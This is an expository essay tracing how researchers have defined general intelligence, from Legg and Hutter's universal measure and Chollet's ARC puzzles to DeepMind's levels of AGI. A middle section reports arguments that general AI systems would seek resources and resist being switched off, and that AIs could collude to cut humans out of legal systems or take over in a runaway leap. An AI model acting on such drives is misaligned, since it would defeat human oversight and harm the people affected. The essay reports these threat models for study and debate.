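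IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. People choose 10 because "add two each time" is simpler, and the test marks that answer correct. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simpler explanations in this way.

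They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity because listing them is almost certainly the shortest way to produce them. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^−K. This is the chance of getting that program by tossing a coin for each bit.

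The universal intelligence of an agent is the sum, over all these environments, of weight times performance:

**Intelligence of the agent = sum over all computable environments of 2^−K × V**

If there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights in the sum would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | V at 3 bits (weight 0.125) | V at 5 bits (weight 0.03125) | V at 10 bits (weight 0.00098) | Total |
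|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The specialist in the simplest environment ranks first, although it is useless in the other two. The all-rounder would have to score about 0.8 in every environment to overtake it. A measure of general intelligence can therefore rank a narrow agent above a general one.

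The example exaggerates the problem by using only three environments. The real sum has infinitely many, and each of the others adds to the all-rounder's total but not to the specialist's. If the weights of all the environments add up to more than 0.25, an agent that scores 0.5 everywhere beats the specialist's 0.125. But the example still shows that the measure combines generality and skill in one number, so a large amount of skill in a heavily weighted environment can make up for a lack of breadth. Goertzel later presented his own formal definition, at the 2010 AGI conference, which distinguishes the generality of an agent's intelligence from its degree.

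### How the measure ranks machines

Legg and Hutter estimated how some simple agents would compare. Deep Blue would score very low because it can do nothing in any environment other than chess, and even if a program for chess needed only 1,000 bits, the game's weight would be about 1 divided by 10^301. A very basic learning program would do better. It keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations, takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This program would lose to any chess player, but it learns simple patterns in many environments.

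A program that also looks ahead would do better still. Legg and Hutter imagined a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Rewards halve with each turn, and on any turn the reward for sliding is 16 times the reward for resting. Over two turns, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest.

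A theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier, would get the highest possible score. At each step AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. They thought it possible that some learning programs would do as well as a person across all computable environments.

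Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on what an agent does. They answered the Chinese room argument by saying that understanding either improves the room's performance somewhere, in which case the measure already includes it, or makes no difference to what the room can do. They were trying to define powerful machines and left the question of whether machines have minds to others.

### Complexity that no program can compute

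Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, in every case. Finding the shortest program requires running all the shorter ones to check that none produces the string. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so mathematicians run a good selection of statistical checks instead. They do not redefine randomness as passing those checks, because someone could then construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed.

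A practical test would have to use a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried this by generating random programs, using each one as an environment and averaging the agent's results. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so simple environments get extra weight without anyone having to compute K. José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish computer scientist, had produced a related test in the late 1990s. His questions look like those in an IQ test, but each has a complexity calculated from a computable version of K that counts running time. For example, continuing a, d, g, j with m has a complexity of 9, and continuing a, a, z, c, y, e, x with g has one of 12. People have taken the test with plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that it tests only prediction, whereas an agent in the real world has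 to act.

### Whose computer?

A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measured length on a *reference machine*, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. A task that takes 10 bits to describe on one reference machine may take 3 on another.

The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes, because any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. But a change of one bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so even a small change in complexity can alter the ranking. Suppose a second machine gives the simplest environment in the table a complexity of 10 bits and the most complex one a complexity of 3. No complexity has changed by more than 7 bits, but the specialist that came last with 0.001 now comes first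 with 0.125, and the former winner comes last.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that this is not guaranteed. Any computable behavior, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI built around one reference machine can also score close to zero on another.

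The proof of the result about AIXI uses an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. If the agent starts with the action AIXI would take, it gets no reward from then on, and if it starts with any other action, it gets the full reward forever. On some reference machines, this environment is so simple that it has 99.9 per cent of the total weight. With such a machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

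AIXI itself can also go wrong if its designer builds it around a bad machine. Leike and Hutter described a version that assigns a high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from a fixed routine. As long as the routine yields a reasonable reward, this version never tries anything else, so it never discovers that this belief is false. If the routine predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will follow it and be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

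Leike and Hutter called the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one of them by accident. Their results therefore don't show that two sensible choices would give very different rankings. But it is hard to say what makes a choice sensible. Leike and Hutter reported that an earlier attempt to find the most natural machine had failed. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to some agreed standard, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike came to the same conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid the cultural bias of IQ tests, where the examiner decides how much each kind of question counts, but in their measure whoever picks the reference machine makes that decision.

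Some critics also reject Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the preference for simple ones. This preference is useful because the no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all environments count equally, and so does not apply to a measure that gives simple ones more weight. But using the preference to judge real agents also assumes that the environments they face are mostly simple, and a hospital or a stock market may not be.

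### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, who had preferred a different order for the letters of AGI, also disagreed about what intelligence is. In 1995 he had defined it as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and computing power, must answer before it has considered everything, and meets problems nobody has prepared it for. A doctor treating an unconscious patient with unfamiliar symptoms is in this position.

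Wang's definition excludes machines that never run short of knowledge or resources. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so a program can look up the best move. Such a program doesn't adapt, so it shows no intelligence by Wang's definition. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible on Legg and Hutter's measure, doesn't qualify either, because it has unlimited computing power.

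Legg and Hutter thought the condition about limited resources was either unnecessary or wrong. If all real machines have limited resources, the definition doesn't need to say so. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

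Wang held that intelligence is what a system needs when it can't work everything out. He did not define it as ability divided by brain size, which is the view the rat example works against. Legg and Hutter's point about powerful computers is stronger. A government worried about a machine that can outplan its generals would still worry if told that the machine has too much computing power to count as intelligent. Wang's definition is more useful to an engineer with an ordinary computer, because she cannot use AIXI's method of considering every possible environment.

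Wang's definition also requires much less breadth than Gubrud's or Nilsson's. A small robot with a weak processor would meet it by learning its way around a changing warehouse, even if it could never do any other job. The definition also has no scale, so it provides no way to measure how much more intelligent a machine would be if it could learn to do the accounts as well.

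## Whether danger comes from general systems: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler, 2001–2022

De Garis had made danger part of the meaning of "artilect". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, instead argued that such machines would be dangerous, and the breadth of the machines' abilities was central to their argument. In their view, engineers know roughly how to make narrow programs safe, but not general ones.

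Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discussed how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. The AI he had in mind was a "seed AI", a program that starts out modest and improves its own design. Such a process might end in what Bostrom called a superintelligence. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defined this as an intellect far ahead of even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from scientific discovery to social skills. Deep Blue doesn't qualify, because it was only smart at chess. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of or whether people can control it.

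### From breadth to danger

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compared narrow programs to animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does. A human can learn to do both by watching them. Humans have even walked on the Moon, although their ancestors never had to deal with a vacuum. A mind that can foresee the consequences of its actions in many domains can reach its goals in ways that nobody planned.

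This ability undermines the usual way of making machines safe, which is to imagine what could happen to them. The designers of a nuclear reactor think about failing valves and rising temperatures, and make sure that neither leads to catastrophe. If somebody puts a cloth in a toaster, it may catch fire, because the designer thought only about bread.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its individual moves, only that the moves would tend to lead to a win. They couldn't store a good move for every chess position, and if they had chosen the moves themselves, it would have played no better than they did. A general system would create this problem in thousands of situations, including some that no human has ever been in. Nobody could test them all, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do. They compared the engineers' position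 to that of an aircraft designer who assures everyone that his plane is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

The full argument has four premises, and each depends on something besides breadth:

- **The system can find means its makers did not foresee.** It must choose actions by their predicted consequences and have some way of carrying them out. A program that could only answer multiple-choice questions would have few means, even if it knew every subject.
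- **Tests in familiar situations don't show what it will do in new ones.** This is true only if the new situations differ in ways that affect its behaviour. The most worrying difference is that the system may have power in the world that it never had in the laboratory.
- **Its goals conflict with people's.** Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky expected researchers who lacked a deep understanding of their own system to get its goals wrong.
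- **It can improve AI itself.** For this to produce a sudden leap, improvements must not become harder to find faster than the system becomes better at finding them.

Narrow programs can also do harm that nobody foresaw. In an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a bank's program rejects black mortgage applicants even though it isn't given their race, possibly because it uses their addresses. But the bank can withdraw the program, which can't plan to prevent this. A bad goal is more dangerous in a more general machine because a machine with more skills has more ways around an obstacle.

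This is a reason to fear general systems more than most narrow ones, but it doesn't show that narrow ones are safe. Someone could use a program that can only design viruses to kill millions of people.

### Does self-improvement need generality?

Yudkowsky debated the last premise at length with Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as an AI researcher. The debate began in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and they later collected the posts in a book. They disagreed about "foom", their word for one AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world.

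As part of his case, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months and computers did the research. If the researchers run on the computers they are improving, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. All the doublings together would take less than 36 months. But if each doubling also needs twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling still takes 18 months.

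Hanson similarly objected that anyone who picks two things that speed each other up and ignores everything else, including diminishing returns, can build a model in which growth accelerates to infinity. Usually, he wrote, dozens of factors develop together and several speed one another up, yet the total still grows exponentially, with only rare jumps to a faster rate.

Yudkowsky expected returns to stay high up to the human level and somewhat beyond. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and very similar in design, yet humans are vastly more capable. He also thought that human thinking had many visible flaws, and that a mind could go well past the human level just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that a modest change in a brain can have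 huge effects, but it doesn't show how hard the next change would be to find.

The premise also requires less breadth than the rest of the argument. In his 2014 book, Bostrom accepted that an intelligence explosion could start from a system that is below human level in most respects but especially good at coding and AI research. A government that watched only for machines with general ability might therefore miss a narrow system that was about to produce such machines.

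### Hanson's reply

Hanson asked his readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool planned to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and come out only when it could dominate most industries. Hanson named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding a few years later and did not come to dominate any industry. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of builders and users.

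Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because Engelbart's team improved its tools while the brains that designed them stayed the same. An AI, he argued, could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing.

Hanson doubted that there was any such single part to rewrite. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, recorded his view that the brain has many different modules and that a single task may use many of them. If a task passes through 100 modules that take equal time, making one of them instantaneous saves only 1 per cent of the time, compared with half if there were two modules. But improving a learning method that had produced all 100 modules might speed up every one of them, so the main question is whether a few methods can produce most of what a capable mind needs.

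In 2014 Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to that of somebody in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Scott Alexander, who had followed the original debate as a blog reader, summarized Hanson's position similarly in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

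Hanson also thought the scale of the predicted leap was implausible. He guessed that an unimportant program would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^20, or about 66 doublings (he rounded this to 60), before it could take over the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double its capacity every two and a half hours. The world economy doubles about every 15 years and would take about 1,000 years to grow as much. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of development to a critical point, then growth by a factor of between 100 and a million, or about 7 to 20 doublings, before the AI could build molecular machines. He said that a leap lasting two years would also support his case.

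The two men agreed on more than this suggests. Hanson expected machines eventually to do nearly all mental work, and guessed that an economy of simulated human brains might double in somewhere between a week and a month. But he did not expect one machine or team to leave the others behind. After debating Yudkowsky in person, he wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that he still thought it very unlikely that a new architecture would take one team from tiny to world-conquering within weeks.

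So Hanson's reply, even if correct, rules out only the danger from a single runaway system. He expected property rights, insurance and courts to handle the other dangers, much as a neighbourhood might let someone raise pit bulls if the owner can pay for any injuries. He thought the machines would leave humans alone because attacking humans would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the machines. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to inspect one another's code could easily agree to cut humans out of the legal system. If so, an economy of many AIs could still be dangerous to humans, even with no AI far ahead of the others.

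### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version had learned from the games of human experts before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The new program started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

A single neural network took the board position as input, gave each possible move a probability, and estimated who would win. The program used these outputs to explore some of the ways the game might continue, which let it pick better moves than the network could alone. It played both sides this way until the game ended, then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the winner came closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle continued. After three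 days, the program played better than any human.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind's program did better without any of it. One laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, whereas Hanson had expected progress to need many components from many companies. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and said he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress because events had been more extreme than he predicted.

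Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. Computers are superhuman at sorting lists, for example, and at making predictions by linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. He thought people would still have to combine many of these tools in complicated ways to do most of the work in an economy, and that this might take centuries at past rates of progress. He said the best evidence about whether broad ability requires complexity would come from systems that have broad ability.

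Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly talking about different things. The training method was general, but each program it produced was narrow. DeepMind made this clearer two months later with AlphaZero, which used one method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. Yudkowsky was right that centuries of human knowledge can turn out to be unnecessary. But the method needed exact rules, a clear winner and millions of practice games, and nobody can run a hospital millions of times to test its decisions. Hanson therefore had some grounds for saying that he could learn little from it about the rest of the economy.

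In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of large single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

### Drexler's AI services

Hanson had argued that no single system would leap ahead. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised the molecular machines that worried Gubrud, went further in a 2019 report for Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He argued that people could have superintelligent abilities in every field without building a general agent. He called his model comprehensive AI services.

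A service, in Drexler's sense, does a bounded task with limited time and resources. It might translate a document, suggest a circuit design or check a proof. Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service proposes designs, another calculates whether they will stand up, and another estimates the cost. The council chooses a design, and none of the services has the goal of getting the bridge built. If the city also needs to know how the bridge will affect eels, and no service can predict that, other services collect data, train a new system and test it. The collection can therefore take on new tasks, which is what people want from a general system, though each service does only its own job.

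Drexler treated the development of AI as another set of services. Engineers already used software to design and test software, and he expected them to automate more and more of the steps. He thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Faster tools would help people build still faster tools, and no machine would have to rewrite itself. Drexler agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could dramatically speed up AI research, but denied that this required a single general mind.

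If he was right, engineers could go back to something like the toaster designer's method and test each service on its own task. They could also limit the information each service has. In an earlier report, Drexler had proposed measuring the information that goes into a specialised problem solver, and returning the solver to a saved state after each task so that it doesn't keep what it has learned. It would be hard for a system that designs turbines to manipulate people if it had never received any information about them.

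One reply is that agents are more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that programs that only advise people will lose out to programs that act. A company whose software waits for a manager's approval at each step will be slower than one whose software doesn't. An agent can also choose which experiments to run or which data to look at, so it may learn faster. Drexler thought that bounded services could supply nearly everything customers wanted from an agent. That seems plausible for building a bridge, since a council will want to discuss the plans anyway, but less so for defending a computer network against an attack that lasts four seconds.

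Another reply is that services can combine into an agent. The city could add a service that breaks a goal into tasks, one that assigns each task to another service, and one that checks the results and tries again after a failure. If somebody gave this arrangement a lasting goal and let it run, it would choose means to an end across many domains, much as the General Problem Solver did in one small domain at a time. Testers who examined each part separately would learn little about the plans the parts could make together. Drexler accepted that people could build agents out of services, but hoped that by then they would also have powerful services to help control such agents. His model therefore describes a safer way to organise AI, but people would have to adopt it and maintain it.

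### Training on each task, or generalising from a few

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, turned the disagreement into a question about training. In a 2020 series of essays, he contrasted two ways to build a system that can do many things. Developers can train it on each task, or train it on some tasks and rely on it to generalise to others with little or no further training.

AlphaGo Zero is a clear case of training on the task itself. Ngo compared this approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, but someone has to design each appliance. His example of generalising is humans, who can learn to do mathematics and run companies even though evolution never trained them for either.

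He expected training on each task to work well wherever data is plentiful, as it may be in much of medicine. It would work badly for running a company, because a strategy can take years to succeed or fail and no developer can collect millions of complete examples. An AI that ran companies well would probably have to learn its skills from other tasks and apply them to this one.

If most valuable jobs are like reading X-rays, Drexler's separate services could do much of the work. If many are like running a company, developers have a commercial reason to build systems that generalise, whose behaviour in new situations is the hardest to test. Ngo thought that the language models of the time already showed some ability to generalise. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in a text, but it could also translate sentences or do simple sums after seeing a few examples.

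### What language models show for each side

Later language models provided the sort of evidence Hanson had asked for in 2017, since one model can write software, discuss a contract and explain a medical test. Their basic design is fairly simple, with the same kind of layer repeated many times. In 2008 Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. These models may not settle whether that is possible, but they have come much closer to it than his remark would suggest. Yudkowsky later said that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued, and that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little design complexity systems needed to generalise.

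But Hanson had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need much less data than a person. He had also said "emphatically not" when someone asked if he was using neural networks, because he didn't think anyone could predict a good outcome from a system they didn't understand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, relied on the collected debate to avoid cherry-picking. A fair reader of that book will find wrong predictions by both men.

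Events so far look more like Hanson's account than Yudkowsky's on whether one project would leave the rest behind. Several companies have repeatedly released models of similar ability within months of one another. Yudkowsky can reply that he expected the leap only after AI passed some threshold. He was confident that a system well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the 20th century, would have passed it, and he was less sure about anything lower. That reply is consistent with what he said in 2008, but it also makes years of close competition only weak evidence against his view.

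Drexler's model has also had mixed results. Many AI products now combine models with search engines, calculators and programs that run code. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model. Anthropic described a research product that year in which a lead model plans an investigation and starts several sub-agents, which each research part of the question and report back. This division of labour resembles Drexler's bridge. However, the planner is a general language model, and so are the sub-agents, which have been given narrow instructions. An engineer can test how well a sub-agent searches for articles, but that test won't show when the underlying model might write code or compose a threatening letter.

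In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argued that developers grow such models more than they design them, and so cannot choose or check what goals the models end up with. They concluded that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had hoped that engineers might inspect a general system's design to find out what it was trying to do, but a neural network's design is mostly a list of numbers that nobody wrote.

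## Definitions that treat generality as a matter of degree, 2019–2026

For most of the time that Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler were arguing about general systems, every working program was plainly narrow. Language models made the line harder to draw. GPT-3 and its successors could attempt many tasks without separate training for each, but they also failed at things most people find easy. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, judged that the chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code competently but were much weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. Their mathematics has since improved greatly, but Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, still described the abilities of AI systems as jagged, and mentioned trouble with spelling. A language model receives text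 in chunks that are often several letters long, so a model that can explain a clause in a lease might still miscount the letters in "landlord".

A model like this isn't narrow, but many people hesitate to call it general while it still makes mistakes a child could spot. Since 2019, several researchers have proposed scales of generality, but they disagree about what the scales should measure.

### Chollet's definition

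In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to judging machines by their skills. He argued that developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like. To make it good at a new card game, for example, they can write an expert's knowledge into it or have it practise a billion times. It will then play well, but that is little evidence of how it would cope with a different game.

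He therefore defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The efficiency depends on three things. *Priors* are what the system already knows about the task when it starts. *Experience* is the useful information it gets from practice. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the situations in the final test differ from those it practised on. If we leave out some weights, each task contributes the following amount, and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks:

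**Contribution of a task = skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)**

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, valued at 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.3 units of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs 4.8 units and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. A program that looks up the right move for every position in noughts and crosses scores zero, because its programmer has already covered every situation it can meet.

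Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. But Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for all possible machines and environments, whereas Chollet thought that measuring intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess only the human range. He reserved "generality" for the ability to handle new tasks across that range, and admitted that this is general only in a limited sense.

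Chollet placed two degrees of generalisation below generality. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs and can do so in new photographs shows local generalisation. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, since kitchens differ in ways its designers can't list. He thought even the most advanced systems of 2019 had arguably not reached broad generalisation.

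For Chollet, the intelligent part of a system is whatever does the learning, and the trained program is only its product. He would look for AlphaZero's intelligence in the training method rather than in the players it produced, and would ask how many games the method needed.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows, on average, about three pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line has continued until it met the obstacle and bounced off. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the height and width of the resulting grid and the colour of every square. A single wrong square makes the answer wrong, though the original rules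 allowed three attempts.

Several features of the design follow from the definition:

- **Limited experience.** Every puzzle has its own rule, so practising on one set of puzzles should help little with the next. People wrote most of them by hand, because a developer could otherwise have worked out the program that generated them.
- **Shared priors.** The puzzles use no words, no facts and no symbols such as arrows. They assume only what some developmental psychologists think humans are born with, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, a sense of small numbers, and simple geometry.
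- **Novelty for the developers too.** Of the 1,000 puzzles, 400 were for training and 600 for evaluation, and Chollet kept 200 of the 600 secret.

Keeping the puzzles secret helps prevent developers from working out their general form beforehand. Thomas Evans had done this for ANALOGY, his 1960s program that solved geometric questions from intelligence tests, so its success was largely evidence of his own intelligence.

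Chollet acknowledged that he had no large sample of human results on ARC and had not shown that success on it predicts success at anything else. He knew that people could solve the puzzles, because at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each of them. He guessed that a machine at the human level on ARC could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but called this "highly speculative".

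Developers later beat the first version using a great deal of computing power, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to resist this, and the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

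That gap seems to support Chollet's view that accuracy alone is a poor measure, although the survey compared performance with cost, while his formula counts information rather than computing. A system that uses expensive computing to work from three examples has still seen only three examples. Chollet said a later definition could include computing, time and energy, and the ARC results are a good reason to include them.

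He had also wanted an interactive test, in which the test-taker could try something, see what happened and try again. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, is such a test, and models' scores on it rose quickly within months.

Critics often object that ARC measures talent for one kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this objection and adds that a system can know more than an educated adult and still score close to zero. Chollet would accept the second point, since he deliberately left out knowledge. The first is harder to answer without evidence he lacked in 2019. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker raises a milder doubt about the definition itself. The speaker agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

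### Levels of AGI

Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind went back to measuring what a system can do. Morris and colleagues rated systems on performance and on breadth separately, so a high score on one couldn't hide a low score on the other, as it can in Legg and Hutter's single number. Their grid, with the examples they gave in 2023 and 2024, looks like this:

| Performance | Narrow | General |
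|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging (about equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent (at least the median skilled adult) | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None yet |
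| 4: Virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman (better than everyone) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues placed AlphaFold at the bottom left of their table because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, but does nothing else. ChatGPT was far less skilled at its tasks, but it could attempt so many that they put it in the general column, as "Emerging AGI". That name surprises people who think AGI either exists or doesn't. Morris and colleagues thought most earlier definitions of AGI corresponded roughly to the Competent level.

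The percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, the comparison group is every adult who is fluent and literate in English. "Competent" is a much higher standard for reading Akkadian, because the comparison group is a small number of scholars.

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to say what share counts as most, but they expected it to be very high and below 100 per cent, since individual people can't do everything either. The share chosen can change the rating. Suppose a system performs at the Expert level on 55 of 100 tasks, the Competent level on 30 and the Emerging level on 15. It is rated Expert if the required share is 50 per cent, Competent if it is 80 per cent and Emerging if it is 90 per cent.

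- If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI.
- If it means at least 80 tasks, the system is a Competent AGI, because it reaches that level or better on 85.
- If it means at least 90, the system is an Emerging AGI, like the ChatGPT of 2023.

They also left open which tasks belong on the list, but they excluded physical work, which would remove the roofer's helper from Nilsson's employment test. They considered the abilities to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help essential to generality. They did not build the test, which they thought would continually need new tasks.

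### More than two columns

The grid treats performance as a matter of degree but still has only two classes of breadth. A language model that could write a decent short essay appears in both columns, at level 2 as a narrow essay writer and at level 1 as a general system. The grid classes both AlphaGo and a car that can drive itself anywhere as narrow, even though the car has to handle roadworks, cyclists and a police officer waving it through a red light, while AlphaGo only has to handle Go positions.

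In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to sorting AI systems by scope into only two classes and proposed five. They count generality as one of four properties of an AI agent, alongside autonomy, efficacy (its ability to affect its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. Rating systems on all four can reveal differences between those that share the label "narrow" or "general". AlphaGo chooses its moves without help but plays only Go. A chatbot without tools can discuss almost anything, but it has little effect on its surroundings unless a person acts on what it says.

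Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for grading agents because regulators who ignore degrees of autonomy will apply the same requirements to very different agents, and so will burden harmless ones or fail to watch dangerous ones. The same reasoning applies to breadth. An inspector can test a car in a long list of road conditions, but no comparable list exists for an agent that might both book a holiday and edit a company's payroll.

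### Adding up ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in California, and many co-authors proposed that an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). To measure versatility, they borrowed a list of abilities from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs intelligence tests. Chollet had thought such lists could inspire tests of machines but shouldn't serve as a strict template, partly because psychologists still argue about what belongs on them.

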